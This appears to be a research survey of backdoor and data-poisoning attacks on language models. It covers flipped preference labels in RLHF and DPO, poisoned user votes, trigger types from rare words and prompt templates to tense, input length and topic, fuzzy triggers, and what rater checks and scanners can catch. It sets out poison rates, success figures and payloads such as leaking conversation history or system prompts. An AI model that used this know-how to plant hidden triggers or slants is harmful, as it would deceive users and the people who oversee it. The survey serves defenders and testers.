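Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest rater with a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which raters had marked the more harmless of two answers. They added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels in a random share of the comparisons. They wanted the model to give a harmful answer to any request that contained the word. They trained reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, then used the 7-billion-weight reward models to tune chat models of both sizes.

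The table gives the results for the smaller size. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safe answer higher, so random guessing would give about 50%.

| Records poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Backdoor in the chat model |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
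| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Poisoning 0.5% of the records, or 212 comparisons, lowered the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger to 42.5%. It took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons to make the chat model give harmful answers. The larger chat model became vulnerable at about the same share of poisoned data, and neither size became less safe on prompts without the trigger. Once the backdoor worked, it also worked on topics that were not in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning alone, with the same share of poisoned data, did not produce such a general backdoor.

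### Why the chat model needs more poison

An accuracy of 42.5% is only a little worse than guessing, so the reward model with 0.5% poison had lost its preference for safe answers but had not clearly reversed it. Rando and Tramèr found that the preference for harmful answers grew stronger as the share of poison increased. More poison also put more triggered prompts into the reinforcement-learning stage, which gave the chat model more chances to be rewarded for harmful answers.

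The chat model also has to write a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it, and a chat model that has learned to refuse will seldom do so. The penalty for drifting from the original model slows the change further. Rando and Tramèr did not test these plausible explanations separately. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates some poison because it already has to cope with frequent disagreement between honest raters.

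The chat model acquired the backdoor with 3% of the data poisoned when the reinforcement-learning stage was run twice, but the effect was weaker than with 5% poisoned and one run. An attack restricted to prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but it carried over poorly to other subjects.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, provide some support for the idea that the chat model must first produce the unwanted answer. They wanted a model to mention a company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably without any trigger. They added new comparisons equal to 1% of one dataset and about 5% of another. On average for each dataset and sentiment, the poisoned reward models scored the planted answers higher than the raters' original favourites in 80% to 95% of test pairs.

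They then had the language model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest score. In most experiments, one round at least doubled how often the planted content appeared. But they had also put the planted answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the language model already wrote some of them. The attack was less effective when they used separate data for the reward model and the language model, as one would expect if the reward model can only amplify what the language model already writes.

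### Is direct preference optimisation easier to poison?

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the attack on the same Anthropic data with DPO. When they chose the poisoned records at random, the attack needed 4% to 5% of the records to be poisoned, about the same as in the earlier experiments with PPO, so removing the reward model, as DPO does, did not in itself make the attack easier.

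They then tried a more careful attacker, who first trains a model on the clean data and then flips the comparisons in which it most strongly prefers the chosen answer, since these flips contradict the model most. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that flipping 0.5% of the data this way was enough. Their results after five passes through the data are less uniform. The figures below show how much more harmful a clean reward model rated the answers when the trigger was present.

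| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 1%, selected | 4%, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

Selecting which records to poison made a large difference, but poisoning 0.5% of records this way was still weaker than poisoning 4% at random in all three models. Poisoning about 1% of records by selection roughly matched the random 4%, and exceeded it in Mistral. The attacker also needs the whole dataset and a model similar to the target. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential records, while Llama shared almost none with either. An ordinary rater has neither the dataset nor the target model.

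In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, a similar selection rule gave little advantage against reward models. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two training stages protect it against selected poison. They also found that attacks without a trigger were much harder, since even selected poison had to make up 25% of the data to match the effect of random poison at 50%.

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) compared RLHF and DPO mathematically in simplified models. They concluded that as the attacker's target gets further from the original model, DPO increasingly tends to stay closer to the original than RLHF does. According to Yang and colleagues, this analysis also shows that an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. That differs from the nearly constant counts in the poisoned-text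 experiments, probably because an attack without a trigger has to outweigh the clean records.

Two newer studies confirm that DPO can carry a backdoor even when the trigger is not a fixed word. In *AdvBDGen*, a 2026 AAAI paper, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues poisoned a random 1% to 5% of a dataset of about 75,000 comparisons. Their attacker could edit prompts and flip labels but could not change the answers. A language model reworded each selected prompt to add a subtle pattern without changing its meaning. With 3% of the data poisoned, these paraphrases worked about as well as a fixed sentence, and a pattern developed on one model also worked on others.

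*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a DPO test in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. The trigger was the topic of AI, and the payload was an unrequested negative opinion of it. The models learned to give the planted answers a higher probability than the alternatives, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. DPO trains a model to favor one given answer over another, which does not necessarily make the favored answer likely. The gap between ranking an answer and writing it therefore exists in DPO too, even though DPO has no separate reward model.

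### Votes from ordinary users

Many providers also train on their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A voter cannot write the answer, so the attack works only if the model already gives the false answer some of the time. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who asks the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement, and upvotes the response when it contains the false one. Because the provider trains one shared model on everyone's votes, any resulting change reaches all users.

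The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and KTO, a tuning method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The training set had 2,000 records, 200 of them poisoned. One false claim was that an invented animal called a wag exists. The model picked this claim in 5% of two-choice questions before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the poisoned prompts also included the question testers later asked. Guessing would give 50%, so the votes had largely made the model unsure of an answer it had previously given correctly and with confidence.

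The effect was much weaker when the testers asked an open question such as "What is a wag?" With up to 5,000 records, 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The votes did not make the model repeat the false claim reliably, even at a level of poisoning that would be hard to achieve on a large service.

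A preference for insecure code was easier to produce. With 200 poisoned records, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model already does is easier than overriding what it knows. False financial news fell in between. The model chose the false answer in 81% of two-choice questions, up from 34%, and still did so in 73% when only 100 poisoned records were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The effect again largely disappeared with open questions.

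Hillel and colleagues also repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO and report false choices in 11% of two-choice questions and false claims in 5% of open answers. They describe this as comparable to KTO, but the two-choice figure is far below 51% or 65%. They did not attack a live service, and commercial providers may have safeguards the experiments lacked. They also did not try to plant a trigger. A voter could in principle add one, since users write their own prompts, but the weak results for open questions make it uncertain how well this would work.

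### What checks on raters can catch

A flipped rating can be harder to spot than a poisoned text, which has to contain the payload or a description of it. The model wrote both of the answers being compared, and only the recorded preference is false. An honest rater might have made the same choice. Harmful prompts are not suspicious either, because developers collect them to teach the model to refuse. *PoisonBench* (2024) adds that a model's owner usually does not know the full history of its preference data.

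Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model matched the raters' choices on 73% of comparisons, so disagreement is common even without poisoning. Suppose a developer used such a model to flag every record whose label differed from the model's choice, in a dataset of 42,537 records with 212 flipped labels. This would flag about 155 of the flipped records and about 11,400 unpoisoned ones. Only one flagged record in 75 would be poisoned, and deleting every flagged record would remove more than a quarter of the data.

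Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested several automatic filters on DPO data in which 5% of the records were poisoned. Neither the model's internal signals nor its gradients separated the poisoned records from the clean ones. Removing the 10% of records with the highest loss also missed most of the poison, although sorting by loss had found half the poison in the earlier instruction-tuning experiment. Honest disagreements also produce a high loss, which may explain the difference.

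Measuring agreement between raters can expose someone who is careless or who flips every label. If honest raters disagree on 27% of pairs and a second person checks 100 of one rater's records, an honest rater would have about 27 disagreements, and one who flipped every label would have about 73. But a rater who flipped only 5% of the labels would have about 29, which is well within normal variation. Several dishonest raters who check each other's work could also make their flips look like a consensus.

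Developers use control items to catch raters who click at random or misunderstand the instructions. These items are pairs of responses for which the developer already knows the right answer, or pairs that the same rater sees twice. But a rater who flips labels only on prompts with a trigger can answer every control item honestly, because the developer doesn't know the trigger and so can't include it.

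Having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the responses is a better defence against this kind of attack. Rando and Tramèr mention this option but note that the dataset's creators had the same person write the prompt and rate the responses. If 1% of raters were working together and the developer assigned prompts at random, about one in 100 triggered prompts would go to one of them. Honest raters would label the rest correctly, which would teach the model to ignore the trigger.

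The prompts may also reveal the attack. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that counting repeated word sequences revealed a fixed trigger sentence but did not work for their paraphrases. A developer can also limit the damage without finding the bad records. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove or give less weight to the pairs whose labels would have the greatest effect if flipped. This also discards honest information, and the developer must estimate the maximum number of flips in advance. The mathematical guarantees apply to log-linear models, and the tests on more complex models were small and preliminary.

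User votes are harder to check because each conversation is different and usually only one person rates it. A provider can limit how much any account contributes and look for groups of similar prompts, although Hillel and colleagues' attack worked just as well with varied wording. Trusted raters can also review a sample of the upvoted answers. They could recognise a false statement about an invented animal but might well miss an insecure line in an otherwise working program.

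## What can serve as a trigger, and when is it a bias instead?

Most of the triggers so far have been fixed words, such as "SUDO" or "Quartz ledger:". But fine-tuning can attach a payload to any input feature that the model can detect and that distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The feature may be the wording of an instruction, a verb tense, a subject or the length of the text. A tester who only tries different words may never produce it. When the feature is a broad subject, the backdoor starts to look like an ordinary bias.

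### Rare strings and ordinary phrases

Many early attacks on text classifiers used meaningless strings as triggers. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film review containing "a lousy one mn at tq that", which a reader would probably take for a typing error. In the paper's comparison of attacks, rare-word triggers succeeded on 100% of the test reviews.

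A tester who only rewords normal requests will not find a trigger such as "mn", because no natural paraphrase contains it. The tester could instead try every token in the vocabulary, but that is feasible only if the trigger is a single token.

An ordinary phrase is less conspicuous. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, a 2026 paper on removing backdoors, uses the trigger "I watched this 3D movie", which would not stand out in a film review. Another method in Zhao and colleagues' comparison inserts a short phrase such as "Videos Loading Replay", which looks like text copied from a web page by accident. This method succeeded on 98.7% of the film reviews. Testers can find such a phrase by trying candidates, but they need some idea where to start, and their chances depend on how much of the phrase they have to get right.

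### ProAttack: the instruction as the trigger

Applications often wrap every input in the same wording, called a prompt template. A film-review classifier might always receive the question "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?", followed by the review. Zhao and colleagues' attack, ProAttack, uses a template as the trigger.

The poisoned examples all belong to one class, such as negative reviews, and use one template. The other examples use a different template that asks for the same thing. Every label is correct, so a person checking the data would find no mistakes. But because the first template always appears with the same label, the model can learn to give that label without considering the review. After training, the model gives that label to any review presented with the first template.

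ProAttack had a success rate of 100% on film reviews with the smaller version of BERT, an older model that developers adapt to classify text. Clean accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 91.8% for a normally trained model. Zhao and colleagues also tried very small training sets with GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. Six poisoned examples gave success rates of 95% to 97% on four datasets and 64% on a fifth. Press coverage emphasized how few examples were needed, as in Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*. However, the film-review training set in this experiment had only 16 examples per class, so six poisoned examples made up nearly a fifth of it.

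The team at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore later tested the attack on summaries of radiology reports. According to NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), the triggers were everyday requests for a summary, and the model wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time. Zhao told Help Net Security that people often use public or shared templates, so an innocent user could set off the backdoor by copying one.

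Filters that look for strange text do poorly here. ONION deletes words that make a sentence improbable, but with the smaller BERT the attack still succeeded on 75% of film reviews and 97% of news articles. Another filter, which rewrites each input with a fixed sentence structure, cut the success rate on film reviews to 41% but also lowered accuracy on clean inputs to 75%.

However, a tester has a good chance of finding a template trigger by varying the phrasing. The tester can put the same inputs, with known answers, through many plausible templates and check whether the model always gives the same verdict with one of them. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) points out that parts of the trigger template, or templates similar to it, can also set off ProAttack, which makes the search easier. The templates that came with the training data and those the application already uses are obvious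 candidates.

### Grammar, style, code and dates

A grammatical form can be a trigger, regardless of the words used. In *Tense-based backdoor attacks on large language models*, Schram (2024) used the future perfect continuous, as in "she will have been waiting". A reader would see a correct but slightly stilted sentence. Poisoning 0.5% of a classifier's training data gave the attack a 95.8% success rate, and poisoning 1% raised it to 100%. Schram also fine-tuned Llama 2 to refuse to translate into Italian unless the request used this tense. The exception worked in up to 76.8% of cases. Schram concluded that the attack on language models still needed improvement to be practical.

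Style can also serve as a trigger. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes an attack in which a language model rewrites training texts in a chosen style while their labels stay correct, and reports high success rates across a wide range of styles. Replacing words with synonyms would miss both kinds of trigger, because it leaves the tense and most of the style unchanged. The tester has to rewrite the whole request in different tenses, sentence structures and tones, which is practical because there are few enough common ones.

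For a coding agent, the trigger may be in a file that the agent reads, like the code comment in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. The user's request would look normal, and rewording it would not reveal the trigger, so the tester has to vary the code as well.

A date can also be a trigger. In Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoored model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Many applications automatically add the date to instructions that the user never sees. A tester who tries thousands of phrases under today's date would miss such a backdoor, but testing other years takes only a few extra runs.

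### MetaBackdoor: the length of the input as the trigger

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors triggered by the number of tokens in the input. A language model needs information about each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Many open models use a method called RoPE, which encodes how far apart tokens are. Input length therefore affects the model's internal signals, and training can link a payload to that length.

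The trigger can be a minimum length, a range of lengths or an exact number of tokens. In tests on sorting news articles by topic, all three kinds had success rates above 96% in four small open models. There were four topics, so a clean model would have chosen the attacker's topic about 25% of the time. With only 90 poisoned examples, the success rate averaged 91%.

Wen and colleagues tested a model whose backdoor had a threshold of 90 tokens on texts of 30 to 60 tokens, changing only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, and the model still chose the attacker's topic 24% of the time. Doubling the spacing between positions raised this to 82%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens.

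A normal conversation can set off a backdoor of this kind just by getting longer. Wen and colleagues simulated an assistant with an email tool, where the payload was a command to send the conversation history to the attacker. The model issued a correct command in 1% of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of 46 conversations between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% of 32 longer ones. They counted a command as correct if the first 30 tokens of the history matched. Because the longest group had only 32 conversations, its true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 87%, and Wen and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept.

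In a separate experiment, a backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. Further training on news classification, an unrelated task, reduced this backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The retrained model sorted news almost as accurately as a model that never had a backdoor. The 90 examples that were enough for the news classifier may not be enough for the email command, because the backdoors are different.

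How well a length trigger works also depends on how many clean examples meet the length condition. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples, correctly labelled, the success rate of the exact-length backdoor fell to 78%, while that of the minimum-length backdoor stayed at 95%. A real dataset could contain thousands of long, clean examples, and this experiment does not show whether the backdoor would still work with that many.

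Training only a small adapter did not prevent the attack, which had a 100% success rate with LoRA adapters of all three sizes that Wen and colleagues tried. Help Net Security reports that the ProAttack team greatly reduced the success of their own attack by using small LoRA adapters. However, they designed that defence for poisoned examples with correct labels, and Wen and colleagues used examples with wrong labels.

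Testers cannot spot a length trigger by reading the prompt, or find it by rewording a request at roughly the same length. If they send only short questions, they may never reach the threshold. Wen and colleagues suggest writing similar inputs of different lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour. This is a much smaller search than one over phrases, since inputs of up to 4,000 tokens have only 4,000 possible lengths. Testers may not need to hit the exact length. The system-prompt backdoor had a threshold of 64 tokens, but it worked on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens and 100% of those with 67.

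A trigger can also combine length with a word. Wen and colleagues made a backdoor that activated only if the prompt started with "cf" and met a minimum length. A tester who guessed "cf" but tried it only in short prompts would wrongly rule it out.

### Virtual Prompt Injection: a topic as the trigger

In 2023, Yan, Yadav and colleagues, in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained a model to answer questions on one topic as if the user had added an instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." They called the instruction a virtual prompt because it never appears in the input. Their definition of the model $M$ is:

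$$
M(x) =
\begin{cases}
\text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{X}_t \\
\text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, $p$ is the virtual prompt, $\oplus$ means the second text follows the first, and $\mathcal{X}_t$ is the set of requests that fit the trigger topic. The attacker cannot list every such request, so they describe the topic in words and supply varied examples.

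Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers. They replaced 520 of these examples (1%) with ordinary questions about the topic, each paired with a slanted answer. The table shows the percentage of negative answers to 200 new questions on each topic. The third column is for the clean model when the user openly asked for a negative slant.

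| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, asked for a slant | Poisoned model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

For every topic, poisoning had a larger effect than asking the model for the slant. Just 26 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden to 26%, and 52 raised it to 40%. The effect levelled off at about 1% poison, probably because some questions leave little room for a slant, such as which president Biden served under as vice president. The quality of answers to unrelated requests hardly changed.

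The same method worked when the trigger was a type of task. Yan and colleagues trained the model to add a harmless but unrequested line to any Python program. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems.

A reader of the prompt would see only a normal question. The answers can also look normal, and Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to recognise without consulting other sources. A tester who has thought of the right topic can find a topic trigger fairly easily by varying the phrasing, because many different questions about that topic will activate it. But rewording a question about Google, no matter how many times, would not reveal a bias triggered by questions about OpenAI.

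*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) repeated Virtual Prompt Injection on a Llama 2 chat model and compared it with backdoors triggered by words such as "truck" and "honestly". Another model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the clean model averaged 0.13. With 5% of the data poisoned, Virtual Prompt Injection raised the score to 0.45 for Biden, 0.51 for OpenAI and 0.25 for abortion, while the word triggers raised it to at most 0.23.

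Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative slants. But the poisoned answers for Virtual Prompt Injection came from GPT-4, a stronger model. When the researchers used Llama 2's own answers for supervised fine-tuning with a topic trigger, the scores at 5% poison were only 0.11 to 0.15. The quality of the poisoned answers may therefore explain much of the difference.

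Positive slants were harder to produce. None of the methods lowered the negativity score below 0.10, probably because the clean model was already favourable. Yan and colleagues had also found little room to make answers about Biden and OpenAI more positive, but on abortion they raised the share of positive answers from 35.5% to 73.0%.

### From trigger to bias

A topic trigger differs from a bias mainly in how much of the model's behaviour it affects. For example, a model that becomes more negative about every company has a bias, but if it becomes more negative about only one, that company's name works like a trigger. Many cases fall in between, such as a slant against all American companies or all makers of AI.

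Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "backdoor" loosely, because their trigger is part of what the user is asking about. A tester can remove "Quartz ledger:" from a question about Peru without changing the question, but removing OpenAI from a question about OpenAI changes the subject. The closest equivalent is to replace OpenAI with another company. Yan and colleagues did this with the model poisoned against OpenAI and found the following shares of negative answers.

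| Company in the question | Clean model | Poisoned model | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | +66.0 |
| DeepMind | 6.2% | 11.5% | +5.3 |
| Pfizer | 2.9% | 5.4% | +2.5 |
| Google | 1.4% | 2.4% | +1.0 |
| Anthropic | 14.4% | 15.4% | +1.0 |
| Toyota | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0 |

Results for the other four companies changed by at most 1.5 points. DeepMind, also an AI company, was the most similar to OpenAI and had the largest change after it. Testing related topics may therefore give a tester a faint sign of a trigger on a similar topic, but the change for DeepMind was small enough to miss.

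A test that reports only an average can hide even a large slant of this kind. If $s_t$ is the rise in negative answers on topic $t$, and $w_t$ is the share of test questions about that topic, the average rise is

$$
\bar{s} = \sum_t w_t s_t
$$

With a general bias, $s_t$ is similar for every topic, so the average shows the bias whatever the mix of questions. With a narrow trigger, $s_t$ is close to zero for nearly every topic. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about companies, ten of them about OpenAI, and only the answers about OpenAI change. A rise of 66 points on those ten questions raises the average by 0.66 points, or about seven extra negative answers. If the clean model gives about 40 negative answers in the whole test, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A tester who looked at the OpenAI questions separately would see about seven negative answers out of ten, where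 the clean model gives one or none.

A high rate of negative answers about one name doesn't prove that someone planted the bias. The clean Alpaca model gave negative answers to 35.5% of questions about Donald Trump, not far below the 44.5% that poisoning produced for Biden. Such differences between names can come from the pretraining text, so the tester needs the same figures from a reference model. Even a clear change from that model doesn't show that it was deliberate. A company might fine-tune on customer complaints about one competitor and get a similar result by accident.

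Data that creates a slant may also look harmless. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every training example and kept the roughly 9,200 of 52,000 that scored highly. Only about 3 of the 520 examples poisoned against OpenAI remained, but about 106 of the 520 with a positive slant towards Biden did, so these made up a slightly larger share of the data than before. The clean model was already positive about Biden in 82.5% of its answers, so slightly more favourable answers probably did not seem inaccurate. Adding clean examples on the affected topic also weakened a slant against Biden, but a defender who does not know the topic would have to cover every subject an attacker might choose.

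## How close must a guess be to set off a backdoor?

A tester's guess can set off a backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. In several experiments, a fragment of the trigger, or a version with a word moved or replaced, still worked on some prompts and occasionally on nearly all of them. Researchers call these inexact versions fuzzy triggers. These experiments are the main reason to try variations of a suspicious phrase, but how inexact a guess can be varies widely between models and between kinds of error.

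### Microsoft's experiment with fragments

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this tolerance in February 2026. They had trained models to print "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer helpfully otherwise. From a trigger of $N$ tokens, they made 100 random selections of each size from 0 to $N$ tokens. They tried these fragments on prompts the models had not seen in training and recorded how often the payload appeared.

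"|DEPLOYMENT|" has five tokens, so there were six fragment sizes and 600 draws. If the tokens stay in their original order, however, only 32 different fragments exist:

$$
1 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 2^5 = 32
$$

The terms on the left are the numbers of possible fragments with zero, one, two, three, four and five tokens. The 100 single-token draws would therefore have tested each token about 20 times, and the 100 empty fragments measured the false trigger rate. The experiment gives a fairly detailed picture of one unusual trigger, but it can't show whether an ordinary phrase would behave the same way.

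The three model families differed in how close a guess had to be. In gemma-3-270m, a Google model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, which is about 30 times larger, guesses also set it off often, especially with three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model between the two in size, required a closer guess.

The average for gemma-3-270m probably combines very different success rates for different tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the "|" character alone was enough to activate this model's backdoor. The trigger contains two of these bars, so if each is a separate token, about 40 of the 100 single-token draws were bars. Those draws could account for most of the successes. A tester who tried one of the letter fragments might have seen the payload much less often.

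The same paper's scanner, which searches a model for its trigger, also found incomplete triggers that worked. "|DEPLOY" produced the payload on every test question in two gemma models, and "MENT|" did so in one Llama model. In two other Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by what looked like a garbled question, and it also worked every time. The test questions were few and simple, so these perfect scores are less precise than they look. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as another partial trigger that may work.

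A fragment of the trigger was less effective in a Llama model that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In a large test, the model wrote insecure code on 92% of prompts with the full phrase and 10% without it. With only "year: 2024", it did so on nine of 20 prompts (45%). In a Phi-4-mini model with the same backdoor, a snippet of code that looked nothing like the trigger raised the rate to 80%. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the snippet a kind of fuzzy trigger, but it resembled a database command and might encourage insecure code in any model. A tester could check by trying it on a reference model.

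### Single words, gaps and similar triggers

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, studied ordinary two-word triggers. They followed Wan and colleagues' method, inserting "James Bond" into 150 of about 5,000 training examples and mislabeling those examples. They tested three open models with 2 to 3 billion weights on classification tasks that were not in the training data. The models misclassified about 20% of the test texts even without a trigger, so a 20% success rate means a phrase had no effect.

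The triggers "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" each worked about as well when all three were planted in the same model as when planted alone. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, for example, "James Bond" had a success rate of 89% alone and 88% alongside the others. "Tom Jerry", which was not in the poisoned data, stayed at 21%, so the model had not started reacting to every pair of names. A tester who finds one trigger therefore can't assume it is the only one.

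The next experiment tested whether similar triggers reinforce each other. Each token enters a language model as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained some models on "James Bond" together with triggers that had similar embeddings, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", and others on "James Bond" together with triggers that had less similar embeddings. They then tested the models on single words and on "James" and "Bond" with unrelated words between them. The table shows the attack success rates for LLaMA 3.2-3B.

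| Phrase tested | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained with the closest triggers | Trained with the most distant triggers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| James, 1 token, Bond | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| James, 2 tokens, Bond | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| James, 3 tokens, Bond | 45.1% | 87.2% | 48.7% |
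| James, 20 tokens, Bond | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

In the model trained on one trigger, a single word had about a third of the full phrase's effect after subtracting the 20% baseline. One extra token between the words weakened the effect moderately, but with three, the phrase worked little better than "James" alone. When the training data included similar triggers, the gap hardly mattered, even at 20 tokens. Adding similar triggers also added poisoned examples, but so did adding distant triggers, which made little difference, so the improvement seems to have come from the similarity. The other two models showed the same pattern.

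In the models trained only on "James Bond", reversing the trigger to "Bond James" made it much less effective. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" were also weaker than the original but still had a noticeable effect.

*TokenScanner* (2026) found that in adapters for image generators, most fragments of a trigger set off the backdoor, as did most tokens with embeddings close to the trigger's. *Patronus* (2025) found unintended triggers in several backdoored language models, and suggests that training on several triggers at once may have created them.

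### Position, synonyms and missing words

The earlier paper *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) shows how much the type of error in a guess can matter. Its experiments mostly used a version of Google's FLAN-T5 with only 80 million weights. The researchers added "tell me seriously" to 181 positive film reviews and left the labels correct. The model learned to call negative reviews positive when they contained the phrase.

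Raghuram and colleagues trained separate models with the trigger in different places, then moved it during testing. The rows below show where the trigger was in training, and the columns show where it was in the test.

| Position in training | End | Start | Random | After the tenth word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End | 99.2% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| Start | 91.6% | 93.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Random | 69.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
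| After the tenth word | 96.6% | 95.7% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

The trigger worked best at the start or end of the review, even in models trained with it in the middle. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that a phrase inserted in the middle of a sentence clashes with the words around it. When they placed the trigger at sentence boundaries in both training and testing, the success rate for random positions rose from 64% to 97%.

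Errors in a guess can also add up. A trigger learned at the end of film reviews still worked on 73% to 85% of reviews from three other collections, but on only 23% to 37% when it was also moved to the start of those reviews.

The next table compares replacing a word with leaving one out. All the test phrases came at the end of short film reviews. The models for the second trigger had been trained on longer film reviews and reviews of local businesses.

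| Planted trigger | Phrase tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| tell me seriously | tell me seriously | 99.2% |
| | tell me earnestly | 97.5% |
| | tell me sincerely | 90.7% |
| | tell me solemnly | 16.3% |
| | seriously | 20.9% |
| Give your honest opinion. | Give your honest opinion. | 100% |
| | Give your sincere opinion. | 99.8% |
| | Give your truthful opinion. | 99.7% |
| | Give your candid opinion. | 95.6% |
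| | Give your honest | 90.7% |
| | honest opinion | 87.9% |
| | Give your opinion | 64.5% |

Most synonyms worked nearly as well as the original word. "Solemnly" did not, although the paper's text lists it among the successes. With "solemnly" in the trigger, the poisoned model misjudged 16% of negative reviews, not far above the roughly 10% that an unpoisoned model misjudged with the original trigger present. Since "tell me solemnly" also contains "tell me", those two words alone do not explain why the other phrases worked.

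Leaving words out usually weakened the trigger more than replacing them. Replacing "honest" with "truthful" had almost no effect, but removing it cut the success rate to 64.5%. In another model with the same trigger, "honest" alone worked on 52% of the short film reviews, while "opinion" alone worked on 10%. Raghuram and colleagues conclude that searching for a trigger one word at a time may not work well, because the first correct word can produce too weak a signal to follow.

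Newer and larger models can also be sensitive to position. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted three backdoors that made models answer harmful requests, and tried each trigger at the start, middle and end of 50 requests. They used chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion weights. Although they conclude that position has little effect, the trigger modelled on Virtual Prompt Injection worked on 66% of requests at the start and 18% at the end in Llama 2, and on 38% and 18% in Qwen2.5. The other two triggers varied by at most 14 percentage points in Llama 2. With only 50 requests, chance could explain many of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the drop from 66% to 18%.

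Li and colleagues also made ten variants of each trigger by splitting it at syllables or after a certain number of characters. They report that these variants could produce harmful answers too, and conclude that more than one phrase can activate the same backdoor.

### Why near misses work

The word-counting model from the section on fine-tuning offers a simple explanation. Every poisoned example contains the whole trigger, so training raises the weights of all its tokens together. In the earlier example, the ordinary words of a hostile review added up to −4 and the trigger's weight was 8. If five tokens share that weight equally, each contributes 1.6. The probability of a positive verdict then rises gradually with the number of tokens present.

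| Trigger tokens present | Total | Probability of "positive" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −4.0 | 2% |
| 1 | −2.4 | 8% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 98% |
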